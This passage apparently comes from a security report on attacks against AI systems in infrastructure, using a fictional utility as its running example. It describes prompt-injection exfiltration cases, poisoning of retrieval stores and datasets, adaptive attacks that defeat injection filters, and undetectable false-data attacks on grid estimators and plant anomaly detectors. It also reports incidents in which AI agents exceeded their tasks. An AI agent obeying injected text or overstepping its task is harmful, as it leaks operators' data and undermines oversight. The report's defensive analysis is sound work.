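The ZombieAgent attack bypassed OpenAI's fix for ShadowLeak. In ShadowLeak, the agent added stolen data to the end of a web address, so OpenAI restricted ChatGPT to opening addresses exactly as it had received them. In ZombieAgent, the malicious e-mail supplied a list of complete addresses, each standing for one character, and the agent spelled out the data by opening the matching addresses in order. The Radware researcher also found a way to make ChatGPT leak every later conversation with the user.

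An operator that uses a hosted assistant might not notice such a theft. In ShadowLeak, the data left OpenAI's cloud directly, so the victim's network monitoring could not detect it. Eastmarch's assistant also runs on a vendor's servers, so the company would depend on the vendor to detect a similar leak.

The calendar flaw let an attacker read private data without using an outside web address. The attacker sent a meeting invitation with instructions in its description. When the user asked Gemini about their schedule, it wrote a summary of the user's private meetings into a new calendar event, which the attacker could read under many companies' settings. An inspection order at Eastmarch could carry data out in the same way, and a check that looks only for suspicious links would miss both attacks.

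### False documents without instructions

A document can mislead an assistant without containing any instructions. Suppose somebody sends Eastmarch a forged advisory that overstates transformer T2's safe operating temperature by 20 degrees. The assistant would quote the figure to an engineer, who might keep running the transformer when it is about to fail. A filter that searches for hidden commands would not flag the advisory.

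*PoisonedRAG*, which Zou, Geng and colleagues first released in 2024, was the first systematic demonstration of planting false passages in the documents that a language model retrieves, according to *TRIS* (2026). The attacker's passage must rank among the top search results for the target question and lead the model to the attacker's answer. An attacker who knows nothing about the search software can get the passage to rank that high by copying the question into it.

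In the earlier two-number example, the question "why is the transformer hot?" had the embedding (0.8, 0.2), and the genuine ticket about a failed fan scored 0.99 against it. A false ticket that opens with the same question might have the embedding (0.85, 0.2), which would score 0.9999 and rank first. If a system retrieves five passages and an attacker supplies five like this, the model may receive only false passages. *PoisonedRAG* succeeded more than 90 percent of the time with five false passages per question.

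Newer attacks use a single false document. *ToxicRAG* (2026) describes one such attack, CorruptRAG, in which the document calls the correct answer outdated and presents the attacker's answer as current. The false documents in the paper's own attack explain why the facts supposedly changed and cite several seemingly independent authorities. Infrastructure operators may find such documents especially hard to spot, because genuine advisories often replace earlier instructions and explain why.

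A large document store makes the attack harder. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* (2026) cites an attempt to reproduce *PoisonedRAG* in which success fell as the store grew from tens of documents to over a thousand. A false passage has to compete with every genuine passage on its subject. At Eastmarch, a false passage about a transformer with 40 tickets would probably have more competition than one about an obscure relay covered by one manual page.

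Agents that search the web face a similar problem with false data. In *Distributed Denial of Science*, Gyevnár, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2026) altered real research datasets and made them available to AI agents on four data-sharing sites. They kept the files private but made them look public to the agents. They then asked three current agents to research five topics, such as the accident rates of self-driving cars, without mentioning any dataset. The agents reached the false conclusion without any caveat in 49.56 percent of 450 runs and flagged the manipulation in only 6 percent. Codex with GPT-5.5 reached the false conclusion without a caveat least often, in 31.3 percent of its runs, compared with 55.3 percent for Claude Code with Opus 4.7 and 62.0 percent for Gemini CLI with Gemini 3.1 Pro.

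Even when agents retrieved both the genuine data and the forgery, they sometimes criticised the methods behind the genuine data and accepted the forgery.

When told to behave like careful scientists, the agents still reached a false conclusion in 16.67 percent of runs. The researchers then added an audit that looked for papers citing the dataset, signs that other people had used it, and statistical anomalies. The audit also compared the dataset with related ones and warned of possible poisoning. The attacker did not fully succeed in any run with the audit. Contradictions with other datasets and simple anomalies, such as impossible values, were the best predictors of a high-risk rating. However, the researchers did not design their forgeries to pass the audit, as a determined attacker could.

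Eastmarch could use the same approach for advisories by comparing each temperature limit with the manual and the supplier's earlier notices. This would be more reliable than judging an advisory by its style. *RAGSentinel* (2026) argues that attackers control the wording of a false document, so they can make it fluent and plausible.

### Success rates in recent tests

Tests of prompt injection on agents give very different success rates. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a competition in which 464 members of the public attacked 13 models. *INFUSE* (2026) and *AutoRedClaw* (2026) used benchmark collections of attacks. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) also used a benchmark, the widely used AgentDojo, and divided its simulated tasks among several cooperating agents.

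| Test | System attacked | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Dziemian and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.5% |
| Dziemian and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8.5% |
| *INFUSE* | Average across models | 19.6% |
| *AutoRedClaw* | Codex with GPT-5.4 | 23.3% |
| *AutoRedClaw* | Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16.7% |
| Peters-Gill and colleagues | GPT-5.5 | 0% |
| Peters-Gill and colleagues | Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% |
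| Peters-Gill and colleagues | GPT-4.1 | 36.1% |

Some of these differences mean little. *AutoRedClaw* ran only 30 cases of this type, so its two figures represent seven successes and five.

The competition's figures are low partly because they are shares of all attempts, including participants' early failures. In most scenarios, an attack also counted only if the agent's final answer gave the user no sign of it. But participants saw the whole conversation before writing their attacks, an advantage real attackers seldom have. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat the rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks.

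The results look worse when counted by scenario, because participants eventually found a successful attack on Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37 scenarios and on Claude Opus 4.5 in 13. Attacks that succeeded against Opus also worked on the other models 44 to 81 percent of the time. An attacker who develops an attack on a resistant model may therefore not need to know which model Eastmarch's vendor uses.

Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that GPT-5.5's score of zero may reflect the attacks in the benchmark rather than general resistance. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, provides evidence for that warning. It reports that fixed attacks had stopped working on leading models by mid-2025. Fewer than 1 percent of the attacks carried over from the public competition succeeded against recent Gemini models and some Claude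 models.

The team then built a stronger attacker, a swarm of AI agents that write injections, test them on the target model, and share notes and their best results. The swarm succeeded against even the most resistant models, and the targets' resistance dropped significantly when the team used more capable attacking agents. The open-weight models Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek 4.1 Flash had particularly low resistance.

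Kurakin and colleagues had the swarm aim for harmless actions unrelated to the user's task. A model may refuse an injected command to delete files because the action is harmful, yet follow other instructions from a document. This matters for Eastmarch, where opening an inspection order looks harmless, so a model might follow an injected instruction to open one. The researchers switched off Google's defences around Gemini, so their results apply to the models alone, not to Google's finished products.

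### Trained resistance and filters

Developers can train a model to ignore injections by showing it examples. OpenAI automated this process with GPT-Red, an attacking model trained alongside a group of defending models. OpenAI rewarded the attacker for successful injections and the defenders for resisting them and finishing the user's task. GPT-Red found working attacks against every earlier model in the GPT-5 series. In scenarios from the public competition, it found more than human testers had. OpenAI used GPT-Red to train GPT-5.6, which the company called its most resistant model to date, but Wallace and colleagues still describe robustness as "far from solved".

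An operator can also place a filter in front of the model. This is usually a smaller model that classifies each document as safe or suspicious. Suppose a filter misses a fraction p of attempts and the attempts are independent. The probability that at least one of n attempts gets through is

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a filter misses 1 percent of injections, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts gets through is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 percent. With 300 attempts, the chance is 95 percent. A contractor could file that many tickets over a year or two. The chance of a theft is lower, because the model might still ignore an injection that passes the filter.

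Real attempts aren't independent, as the competition results show. Participants made about 12,000 attempts on Claude Opus 4.5, or roughly 320 per scenario if spread evenly, and 0.5 percent succeeded. Independent attempts at that rate would have left about seven of the 37 scenarios unbroken, but 24 stayed unbroken. The successes were concentrated in certain scenarios, so repeating an attack achieves less than the formula implies, although an attacker who learns from each failure can do much better.

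In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences against adaptive attacks, in which a program or a person proposes an injection, scores the result, keeps the most promising versions and tries again. The original evaluations of most of the defences had reported attack success rates near zero. The adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of the defences.

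| Defence against prompt injection | How it works | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks which text the model should trust | Above 95% |
| Prompt sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the retrieved text | Above 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on examples of injections | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor | A separate model screens the text | Above 90% |
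| PIGuard | A separate model screens the text | 71% |
| MELON | Runs the agent again with a different request and checks whether it calls the same tools | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the defence |

Fixed attacks had succeeded as little as 1 percent of the time against spotlighting and sandwiching, and 2 percent of the time against MetaSecAlign. The researchers also held a contest with over 500 participants. Together, the participants succeeded in every one of a selected set of scenarios, while the automated search succeeded in 69 percent of them.

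These conditions favoured the attacker. The researchers set no tight limit on computing power, and their program received a score showing how confident each filter was in its decision. A contractor at Eastmarch would not see that score, but might be able to buy the same filter and practise on it. Some of the 12 defences address jailbreaks, in which users try to get forbidden content out of a model, so they have little bearing on Eastmarch's tickets.

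Later studies found smaller but still serious gaps between fixed and adaptive attacks. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports that adaptive attacks succeeded up to 50 percent of the time against defences that had done well on fixed attacks, although it used 40 cases selected for their vulnerability. *AutoDojo* (2026) tested ten defences on five models and found that many either were insecure or made the model much less useful. Models were particularly vulnerable when users made vague requests. A request such as "deal with the open tickets on Alder" gives the model little basis for deciding which instructions in a ticket to ignore.

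Nasr and colleagues still consider filters useful because they are easy to install and stop unsophisticated attacks. But an operator can learn little from a vendor's claim that its filter blocks 99 percent of injections unless the testers adapted their attacks to the filter.

### Designs that restrict the flow of data

CaMeL, a design that Debenedetti and colleagues proposed in 2025, does not depend on a model recognising an injection. It uses two language models and an interpreter, which is ordinary software that runs a program step by step. *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains how these divide the work. A planning model reads the user's request and writes a short program, but never sees the retrieved documents. A quarantined model extracts information from the documents, but cannot call tools. The interpreter runs the program and labels every value with its source and the people who may read it.

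CaMeL might turn the engineer's request to inspect the fan at Alder into a program with three steps: search the tickets, ask the quarantined model for the asset number and the fault, and open an inspection order with the result. The contractor's hidden paragraph could make the quarantined model return the wrong fault, but it could not add a step that fetches the planner's note. If the search itself returned the note, a security policy could stop the interpreter from copying anything derived from the note into an order that contractors can read.

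The policy checks matter because an attacker can alter a value without adding a step. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reran CaMeL with the checks off, and 138 of 141 injections in one test category succeeded with one model. With the checks on, CaMeL blocked every attack but became much less useful.

In two of the attacks that succeeded with the checks off, the user had asked the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely, so the planning model wrote a program that could carry out whatever the file contained. An Eastmarch engineer who tells the assistant to "do what the advisory recommends" would create the same vulnerability.

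CaMeL also makes agents less capable, since the planning model has to write the whole program before the agent reads the documents. Peters-Gill and colleagues measured the loss on AssetOpsBench, a set of industrial maintenance tasks, with no security policies in place. CaMeL reduced the share of tasks completed by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models. For the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the loss was 13.4 points.

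The loss is larger for small models, which an operator might choose so that its data stays on its own computers. In *CapLite*, Xu, Liu and Nakayama (2026) tested several designs on 15 open-weight models, most of them small. In one design, Progent, the agent's own model writes a list of permitted actions and ordinary code enforces it. Before the agent reads any documents, the researchers' own design, CapLite, fixes every action that changes something. It also requires details such as the recipient or amount to appear in the user's request.

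| Design | Tasks completed without an attack | Successful attacks out of 13,935 | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 59.4% | 2,322 | 28,000 |
| Progent | 43.8% | 676 | 63,400 |
| CaMeL | 24.9% | 20 | 93,700 |
| CapLite | 28.1% | 0 | 17,100 |

CaMeL scored low partly because small models wrote programs that did not run, which happened in 68 percent of cases with one model. The lists of permitted actions that the models wrote for Progent let attacks through on 14 of the 15 models.

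On a small set of new cases in *The Devil is in the Context* (2026), the filter PromptArmor let 7.5 percent of attacks through and kept usefulness at 90 percent, while CaMeL let 2.5 percent through and kept usefulness at 27.5 percent. This comparison may favor the filter too much, because the set of cases was fixed and Nasr and colleagues' results suggest that similar filters do much worse once attackers adapt.

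Researchers know less about how well designs like CaMeL withstand adaptive attacks. None of the 12 defences that Nasr and colleagues broke restricts data flow in this way. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (June 2026) described the question as open. Xu and colleagues later tried two attacks designed for CapLite, and all 272 attempts failed. They argue that no wording of an attack can succeed, because code makes the security decisions. That argument applies only to what the code checks, and neither attack searched for weaknesses as persistently as Google's swarm did.

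The protection can also fail when several agents work together. Peters-Gill and colleagues connected three agents, each with its own CaMeL, and hid an instruction in a database of job applicants. The first agent retrieved the data, and a coordinating agent included a summary of it in a request to a third agent, which sent messages. The third agent's planning model treated the whole request as coming from a trusted user and e-mailed the applicants' details to an outsider. The researchers fixed this by passing instructions and data between agents separately. In their tests, this stopped every attack but reduced usefulness on the maintenance tasks by another 3.2 percentage points.

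CapLite would not fully protect the Alder note because it doesn't restrict free text. The contractor's ticket could still influence the description of an inspection order the engineer had requested. CaMeL could block that leak if Eastmarch wrote a suitable policy and labelled its topology notes correctly. Neither design checks whether a document is true, so both would pass on a wrong temperature limit from a forged advisory.

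## False sensor data fed to models that monitor physical processes

Much of the AI in infrastructure works on numbers from sensors. False data injection means falsifying sensor measurements so that the software that interprets them estimates the state of the physical system incorrectly. Unlike data poisoning, it affects software that is already in use, so the attacker doesn't have to wait for the next retraining. The idea predates modern AI. *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids* (Liu, Ning and Reiter, 2009) showed that an attacker could get past the standard error check in grid control rooms, which involves no machine learning.

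### State estimation and its error check

Grid meters are slightly inaccurate and sometimes fail, so operators run a state estimator, a program that finds the condition of the whole grid that best fits all the readings. They use the result to check whether the grid would keep working if it lost a line and to decide how much each power station should produce. A wrong estimate could lead them to overload a line that looks safe.

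Liu and colleagues used a simplified linear model of the grid:

z = Hx + e

Here z is the list of m meter readings, e is the list of meter errors, and x is the list of n unknown state variables. In this model, the state variables are the voltage angles at the buses, the points where lines meet, usually in substations. Power flows from a bus with a larger angle to one with a smaller angle. The matrix H depends on how the lines connect and on each line's reactance, a measure of how strongly the line opposes alternating current.

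The estimator chooses the x̂ that minimises the squared differences between the actual readings and the readings the model predicts, with more weight on accurate meters:

x̂ = (HᵀWH)⁻¹HᵀWz

W contains the weights. The program then computes the residual, ‖z − Hx̂‖, which is the size of the remaining mismatch. A broken meter's readings usually conflict with those of neighbouring meters, which increases the residual. If the residual exceeds a threshold τ, the program raises an alarm.

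Now suppose an attacker picks any list of errors c and adds a = Hc to the readings. The estimate shifts by (HᵀWH)⁻¹HᵀWHc, which is simply c. The new residual is

‖(z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c)‖ = ‖z − Hx̂‖

The two Hc terms cancel, so the attack leaves the residual unchanged. The false readings are as consistent with one another as the true ones were, because they correspond to a state the grid could be in.

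### An example with three buses

As an example, consider a grid with three buses and a line of reactance 1 between each pair. Bus 1 is the reference, so its angle is set to zero and only the angles at buses 2 and 3 are unknown. The rows of H are (−1, 0) for line 1–2, (0, −1) for line 1–3 and (1, −1) for line 2–3. If the true angles are −0.10 and −0.20, the meters read 0.10, 0.20 and 0.10. With one unit equal to 100 megawatts, the lines carry 10, 20 and 10 megawatts.

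| What the attacker does | Line 1–2 | Line 1–3 | Line 2–3 | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Changes one reading | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.029 |
| Changes two readings together | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0 |

In this grid, the readings for lines 1–2 and 2–3 must add up to the reading for line 1–3. After the single change, they add up to 0.25 instead of 0.20. The best fit spreads the 0.05 discrepancy evenly over the three meters, which gives a residual of 0.05/√3, or about 0.029. The coordinated change uses c = (−0.05, 0), so a = (0.05, 0, −0.05), and the sum is correct again.

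Even the single change might go unnoticed if the meters are not accurate enough. If their normal errors have a standard deviation of 0.01 and the operator accepts false alarms 5 percent of the time, the alarm threshold τ is about 0.020 and the change sets off the alarm. Doubling the standard deviation raises τ to about 0.039, which is too high for the change to trigger it.

Extra meters make the attack harder. If the operator also measures the power entering or leaving the grid at each bus, bringing the total to six meters, the attacker has to falsify five of them to produce the same false angle. No other undetectable attack on this grid needs fewer.

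### What the attacker must know and control

Liu and colleagues tested the attack on five standard simulated grids, the largest with 300 buses and 1,122 meters. In each grid, four well-chosen meters were enough to introduce some undetectable error. An attacker who wanted to falsify one specific state variable without changing the rest usually needed ten meters or fewer. But an attacker who could not choose the meters needed 30 to 70 percent of them for a reasonable chance of success.

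Four meters can be enough because most buses connect to only a few others. In these simulations, a bus connected by a single line affects only four readings, one at each end of the line and a power reading at each of the two buses. An attacker who knows the topology can find such weak points in a fraction of a second.

The researchers acknowledge that the attack is difficult because the attacker needs H, which power companies usually keep secret, and must alter readings before the estimator uses them. The simulations used the linear model, but real alternating-current grids are nonlinear. Chen, Lakshminarayana and Poor (2025), in *Moving Target Defense Against Adversarial False Data Injection Attacks In Power Grids*, give the equivalent attack for the nonlinear model. It requires knowledge of the grid's layout and an estimate of its present state.

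Topology notes stolen from Eastmarch would supply much of H, but machine learning may let attackers manage without it. *Exposing Noise-Deficiency Signatures of Deep Learning-Based False Data Injection Attacks* (2026) describes attacks in which a neural network learns from old measurements to generate plausible false ones, with no explicit model of the grid. Researchers have done this on simulated grids of 14 and 118 buses. Old telemetry may therefore be more useful to attackers than its age suggests.

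### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that somebody has altered slightly to make a trained model give a wrong output. For an input x with correct output y, the attacker looks for a change δ that

maximises L(f(x + δ), y), with |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every i

where f is the model, L is its error and ε is the largest change the attacker allows in any one input. The weights stay fixed. The attacker computes the gradient of L with respect to the inputs, which shows whether to raise or lower each one.

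Small changes to many sensor readings can add up to a large error in a model's output. Suppose a forecasting model uses 72 hourly temperatures, and a one-degree rise in any of them moves the forecast by 0.5 megawatts, up for some hours and down for others. If every temperature is wrong by one degree in a random direction, the errors mostly cancel and typically move the forecast by about 4 megawatts. An attacker who chooses the directions so that every error pushes the forecast the same way can move it by 36 megawatts.

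### Hiding an attack from a water plant's detector

Most research on industrial anomaly detectors uses data from SWaT, a small working water-treatment plant in Singapore built for research, and WADI, a related distribution network. The recordings include several days of normal operation and several days of staged attacks. As *Adversarial Sample Generation for Anomaly Detection in Industrial Control Systems* (2025) explains, a falsely low tank reading can start a pump and risk an overflow. A detector that predicts each sensor's value from the others may flag the false reading, so the attacker has to fool the detector too.

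*Budgeted Indirect Adversarial Attack on Graph-Based Anomaly Detection in Sensor Networks* (Xaviar and Ardakanian, 2025) assumes that the operator has secured the most important sensor, such as a tank's level gauge. The paper's attack, BETA, alters the readings of five other sensors to change whether the detector flags the secured one as anomalous. The attacker can query the detector and knows which sensors it treats as related, but doesn't know its weights or training data. The attacker uses the answers to train a substitute model, then finds the most influential sensors and computes the changes to their readings.

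The researchers measured the results by F1, a score that reaches 1 when a detector finds every anomaly and raises no false alarms.

| Data and detector | No attack | Random values in five sensors | BETA on five sensors |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWaT, GDN | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.38 |
| SWaT, TopoGDN | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.44 |
| WADI, GDN | 0.79 | 0.54 | 0.45 |
| WADI, TopoGDN | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.56 |

SWaT has 51 sensors and actuators and WADI has 127, so five is a small share. But random values did much of the damage against GDN, which suggests that this detector is fragile even without a clever attacker. F1 also combines missed anomalies with false alarms, so these scores do not measure how often BETA would hide a real attack. An engineer who knows the tank might notice some of the changes that the researchers call imperceptible, which can be as large as a tenth of a sensor's range. BETA's attacker must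 also intercept the readings from all the sensors before sending the altered ones.

Earlier work shows more clearly how physical relationships limit an attacker. In *Constrained Concealment Attacks against Reconstruction-based Anomaly Detectors in Industrial Control Systems*, Erba, Taormina and colleagues (2019) tested replay, in which the attacker plays back old, normal readings during an attack. Replay increased the number of alarms unless the attacker controlled at least 95 percent of the readings, because a replayed tank level doesn't match the current flow. The researchers then designed attacks that respect such relationships. These attacks required control of fewer sensors and also worked in real time on an industrial testbed. *Out of Sync, Out of Sight* (2026) cites a separate study on SWaT by Zizzo and colleagues, in which the attacker could hide real attacks by altering an average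 of 2.87 of 12 monitored sensors.

The difficulty of these attacks varies between plants. *Constrained Adversarial Perturbation* (2025) restricted its attacks to changes that preserved the relationships between sensors found in normal data. On the paper's measure of success, the attacks scored 91.2 on SWaT and 25.6 on WADI. Results from SWaT, which most of these studies use, may therefore be a poor guide to other plants.

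These attacks assume that somebody can already rewrite values from field devices. An intruder with that much access can often do damage directly, and deceiving the detector mainly delays discovery. *Out of Sync, Out of Sight* describes an attack that instead changes when network data reaches an intrusion detector and leaves the values alone, so a check on the values would find nothing wrong. An attacker who can reach the historical data used for training can also corrupt it. *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* (2026) found that detectors that scored well on clean data were not necessarily robust to corrupted training data.

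### Misleading a load forecaster

An attacker can reach a load forecaster more easily than a substation meter because the forecaster uses weather data from outside the company. In *Cyber Resilience Assessment of Unbalanced Distribution System Restoration* (2025), Chao, Ma and Zhang studied forecasts that operators use to restore power after a blackout. Operators reconnect customers in stages, and the load at each stage must match the available generation.

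Each forecast used 72 hours of data. The attack ranks the weather entries by how strongly they affect the forecast and changes only the top few. An attacker who can't see inside the model can find these entries by raising and lowering one at a time and comparing the forecasts. Changing ten entries increased the forecast error 2.4 times as much as a standard attack did for one type of neural network, and 3.4 times as much for another.

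The researchers then used the false forecasts to plan how to restore a simulated 123-bus network, which they divided into four self-contained sections. They tested the plans against the true loads.

| Section | Fewest altered entries that caused a failure | Share of load left without power |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No failure | 0% |
| 2 | 6 | 21.6% |
| 3 | 8 | 1.2% |
| 4 | 4 | 81.0% |

Section 4 failed when the true load was 2,844 kilowatts and the plan had assumed 2,822, a difference of less than 1 percent. An error of almost the same size had caused no trouble at the first stage, when the only limit on the generators that balance supply and demand was their maximum output. Later, they could change their output only in limited steps.

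This makes the 81 percent result less alarming than it seems. Chao and colleagues assumed that the forecasts would be accurate without an attack, but real forecasts routinely miss by more than 1 percent, and the researchers describe demand after a blackout as very hard to predict. A restoration plan with so little margin would probably fail even without an attack. The study does show that the size of a forecasting error is a poor measure of its harm, which depends on how much spare capacity is available at that moment.

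False data fed to forecasting models also has to be consistent over time to be believable. The temperature at 3 p.m. is an input to the forecasts made at 4, 5 and 6 p.m., so an attacker who gives it a different false value for each forecast creates a contradiction. *Temporally Unified Adversarial Perturbations for Time Series Forecasting* (2026) calls this inconsistency an overlooked problem in earlier attacks, so some published success rates may be too high. *Does Demand Response Increase Vulnerability to Cyber Attacks by Adversarial Data Modifications?* (2026) reports another limit, on attacks against the electricity-price forecasts that factories use to schedule production. Stronger attacks caused larger errors, but above a strength of 0.1 on the study's scale they were no longer stealthy.

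Newer forecasters are also vulnerable. *Detect, Repair and Audit* (2026) cites an attack that works on forecasters based on language models and requires only queries and small changes to the input. The paper also warns that corrupted meter readings could cause bad market decisions at a virtual power plant, a group of small generators and batteries that trade as one.

### From a false forecast to dispatch

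Suppose somebody tampers with Eastmarch's weather feed so that tomorrow evening looks five degrees warmer than it will be. If demand rises by 8 megawatts for each degree the temperature drops, the forecast will be 40 megawatts too low. Actual demand at 6 p.m. will be 1,240 megawatts. The scheduling desk arranges enough generation to meet the forecast, plus a reserve of 60 megawatts.

| Forecast | Generation and reserve | What else happens | Result at 6 p.m. |
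|---|---|---|---|
| 1,240 (correct) | 1,300 | Nothing | 60 megawatts of reserve left |
| 1,240 (correct) | 1,300 | A 50-megawatt generator fails | 10 megawatts of reserve left |
| 1,200 (too low) | 1,260 | Nothing | 20 megawatts of reserve left, at a higher cost |
| 1,200 (too low) | 1,260 | A 50-megawatt generator fails | Eastmarch disconnects 30 megawatts of customers |
| 1,280 (too high) | 1,340 | Nothing | Eastmarch pays for 40 megawatts it doesn't need |

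*All figures are illustrative.*

The false forecast alone costs money. Customers lose power only if something else goes wrong the same evening or if the error exceeds the reserve. *Exploiting Vulnerabilities of Load Forecasting Through Adversarial Attacks* (2019) likewise states that a forecast that is too high makes operators start unnecessary power stations, while one that is too low uses up reserves and may force operators to disconnect customers.

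Eastmarch would also have time to react. Control-room engineers would see demand running above the forecast during the afternoon and could call for more generation if a nearby plant could start quickly. The scenario in the restoration study is more worrying because operators have little reserve to respond with after a blackout.

### What a learned model adds

AI did not create this weakness, since conventional estimation also accepts false readings that are consistent with each other. Neural networks can even reduce it by catching many of the attacks Liu and colleagues described, because they learn which grid states are normal as well as which are physically possible. In the three-bus example, a network might have learned that line 1–2 never carries 15 megawatts at that hour.

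A skilled attacker can evade the network too, but any change made to fool it must also keep the residual small enough to pass the old test. An operator who adds a learned detector and keeps the old test is therefore better protected than before, even if the detector is imperfect. Adding the detector becomes dangerous if the operator drops the old test or uses the detector to justify protecting fewer meters.

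The attacks that a learned model will miss are harder to identify than those that the residual test will miss. Engineers who know H can work out every attack that will pass the residual test and which meters to protect, but no comparable calculation finds every attack that a large neural network will miss.

For forecasting models, the comparison is less clear. A simple formula that adds 8 megawatts per degree would also give a wrong forecast if the temperature reading were false. A neural network may also react strongly to a few odd combinations of inputs that an engineer would not think to check. Chao and colleagues found that the more complex of their two networks was more sensitive in most cases, but they did not also test a simple formula, so the study can't show how much of the vulnerability comes from AI.

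### Evidence for cascades

Liu and colleagues warned that false readings could lead to large blackouts, but their experiments stopped at the false estimate and did not simulate what operators would do next. Chao and colleagues traced the effects of a false forecast as far as customers losing power, but only within one local network.

Failures spread between sectors through physical supply. If Alder substation loses power, the hospital and the waterworks lose their supply, whatever the cause. Operators that share a supplier could also fail together. If several grid companies bought forecasts from the same tampered weather service, they might all run short of power on the same evening and have none to share. There is still little evidence that a false input to one AI system has caused failures across sectors. The cascade that Thapa and colleagues describe, in which a grid assistant's bad advice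 puts stress on neighbouring systems, is hypothetical.

### Protecting meters and checking the physics

An operator can block the attack on state estimation by securing the right meters. In the three-bus grid, securing the meters on lines 1–2 and 1–3 against falsification would determine both unknown angles, so the attacker could no longer shift either. In general, the operator needs at least as many secure meters as there are state variables, which means 299 for the 300-bus grid. Securing fewer meters still increases the number of others an attacker must falsify. Some operators could check selected buses with phasor measurement units, which measure voltage angles directly, but Chen and colleagues note that such upgrades are expensive.

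Their own proposed defense keeps changing what the attacker needs to know. Devices on some lines alter those lines' reactance every few hours, which changes H, and a pool of ten neural networks votes on whether the readings are false. The researchers simulated this on a 14-bus grid against an attacker who knew the old settings.

| Defence | Attacks detected | Increase in generation cost |
|---|---|---|
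| Ten networks | 94.2% | None |
| Large changes in reactance | Over 99% | 1.6% |
| Ten networks and small changes in reactance | Over 99% | 0.1% |

The changes in reactance have to be large if they are the only defence. In the three-bus grid, if the attacker used the old H, raising the reactance of line 1–2 by a quarter would increase the residual from zero to only about 0.007, well below the threshold of 0.020. The detection rates also leave out false alarms. An attacker who learned the new settings in time would regain much of the advantage.

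Water plants can check sensor readings against physical laws. For instance, a tank's level should rise if its inflow exceeds its outflow. *Physics-Attested Federated Learning* (2026) tested how many staged attacks broke such rules. Nine rules caught 20 of 35 attacks on SWaT, but seven rules caught only 3 of 14 on WADI. WADI doesn't measure all the water its consumers use, so the program could not compare inflow with outflow. Operators can use a physical law as a check only where they have enough meters to apply it. According to *Physics-Constrained Digital Twins for Sensor Integrity in Urban Pedestrian Flow* (2026), nobody has measured how far a strict conservation law reduces a careful attacker's options.

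Comparing two records of the same process can also help detect false data. *Recovering Process Variables from Industrial Network Traffic via Search-Based Optimization* (2026) includes test cases in which the supervisory records look normal while the records closer to the machinery contain the attack values. An operator who sees only the supervisory screens would miss the attack, but a program that compared both records could find it.

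### Safety systems and manual operation

Some protections work without detecting the attack. A float switch that cuts power to a pump when the tank is nearly full works even if every networked sensor reports a low level. A protective relay on a power line can trip based on its own measurement of the current. These devices limit the damage only if the attacker can't reprogram them through the same network. Spare generation similarly covers forecast errors, whether an attacker or an unexpected cold front caused them. Chao and colleagues recommend keeping more of the flexible generation free for the later stages of a restoration.

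Staff can also take manual control. *Design and Detection of Covert Man-in-the-Middle Cyberattacks on Water Treatment Plants* (2025) surveyed real incidents and concluded that manual intervention had so far prevented contamination, although attackers could already disrupt plants' internal operations. Manual control works only if staff have a reason to distrust their screens and another way to see what is happening. An Eastmarch engineer who switches off the forecasting model but keeps reading the same falsified meters is still misled. The engineer needs to read a gauge on the equipment itself or phone a colleague at the substation who can.

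## What recorded incidents show

Researchers carried out nearly all the attacks described so far, on simulated grids, test plants and commercial products. The incidents that have affected real organisations are mostly simpler.

| Incident | What went wrong | Data reached | Who or what raised the alarm | How long it took |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CISA, summer 2025 | An official uploaded documents to ChatGPT | Contracting documents, sensitive but not classified | Automated security warnings | Apparently at once |
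| Amazon Q, July 2025 | An outsider got malicious code into an official update | None | Outside researchers | 6 days from release |
| Salesloft Drift, August 2025 | Thieves used stolen access tokens | Customer records and credentials | Salesloft | 12 days from the first theft |
| Medicare statistics portal, June 2026 | An OpenAI agent exceeded its task | Aggregate statistics and internal files | OpenAI | Up to 54 days |
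| Indian organisations, disclosed October 2026 | AI developers' agents exceeded their tasks | Business records, including personal data | The AI developers | Not published |

### An official's uploads to ChatGPT

In January 2026, Politico reported that Madhu Gottumukkala, the acting director of CISA, had uploaded sensitive contracting documents to the public version of ChatGPT in summer 2025. The uploads set off several automated warnings. CISA normally blocks ChatGPT, but its head of public affairs told MeriTalk that Gottumukkala had permission to use it for a short time "with DHS controls in place", referring to the Department of Homeland Security, CISA's parent department.

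CISA says Gottumukkala last used ChatGPT in mid-July 2025, but Politico reported warnings from as late as the first week of August. Senator Charles Grassley (2026) wrote to Gottumukkala in February to ask for a copy of every uploaded document and the findings of an internal DHS review. Grassley also asked whether anyone had tried to get OpenAI to remove the files.

The official had an approved exception to a ban, so this was not shadow AI, and the agency's monitoring appears to have worked. It is harder to control what happens to such material afterwards. The National reports that OpenAI admitted its research agents had posted 53 images from ChatGPT users to image-hosting sites.

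### Stolen tokens and a tampered update

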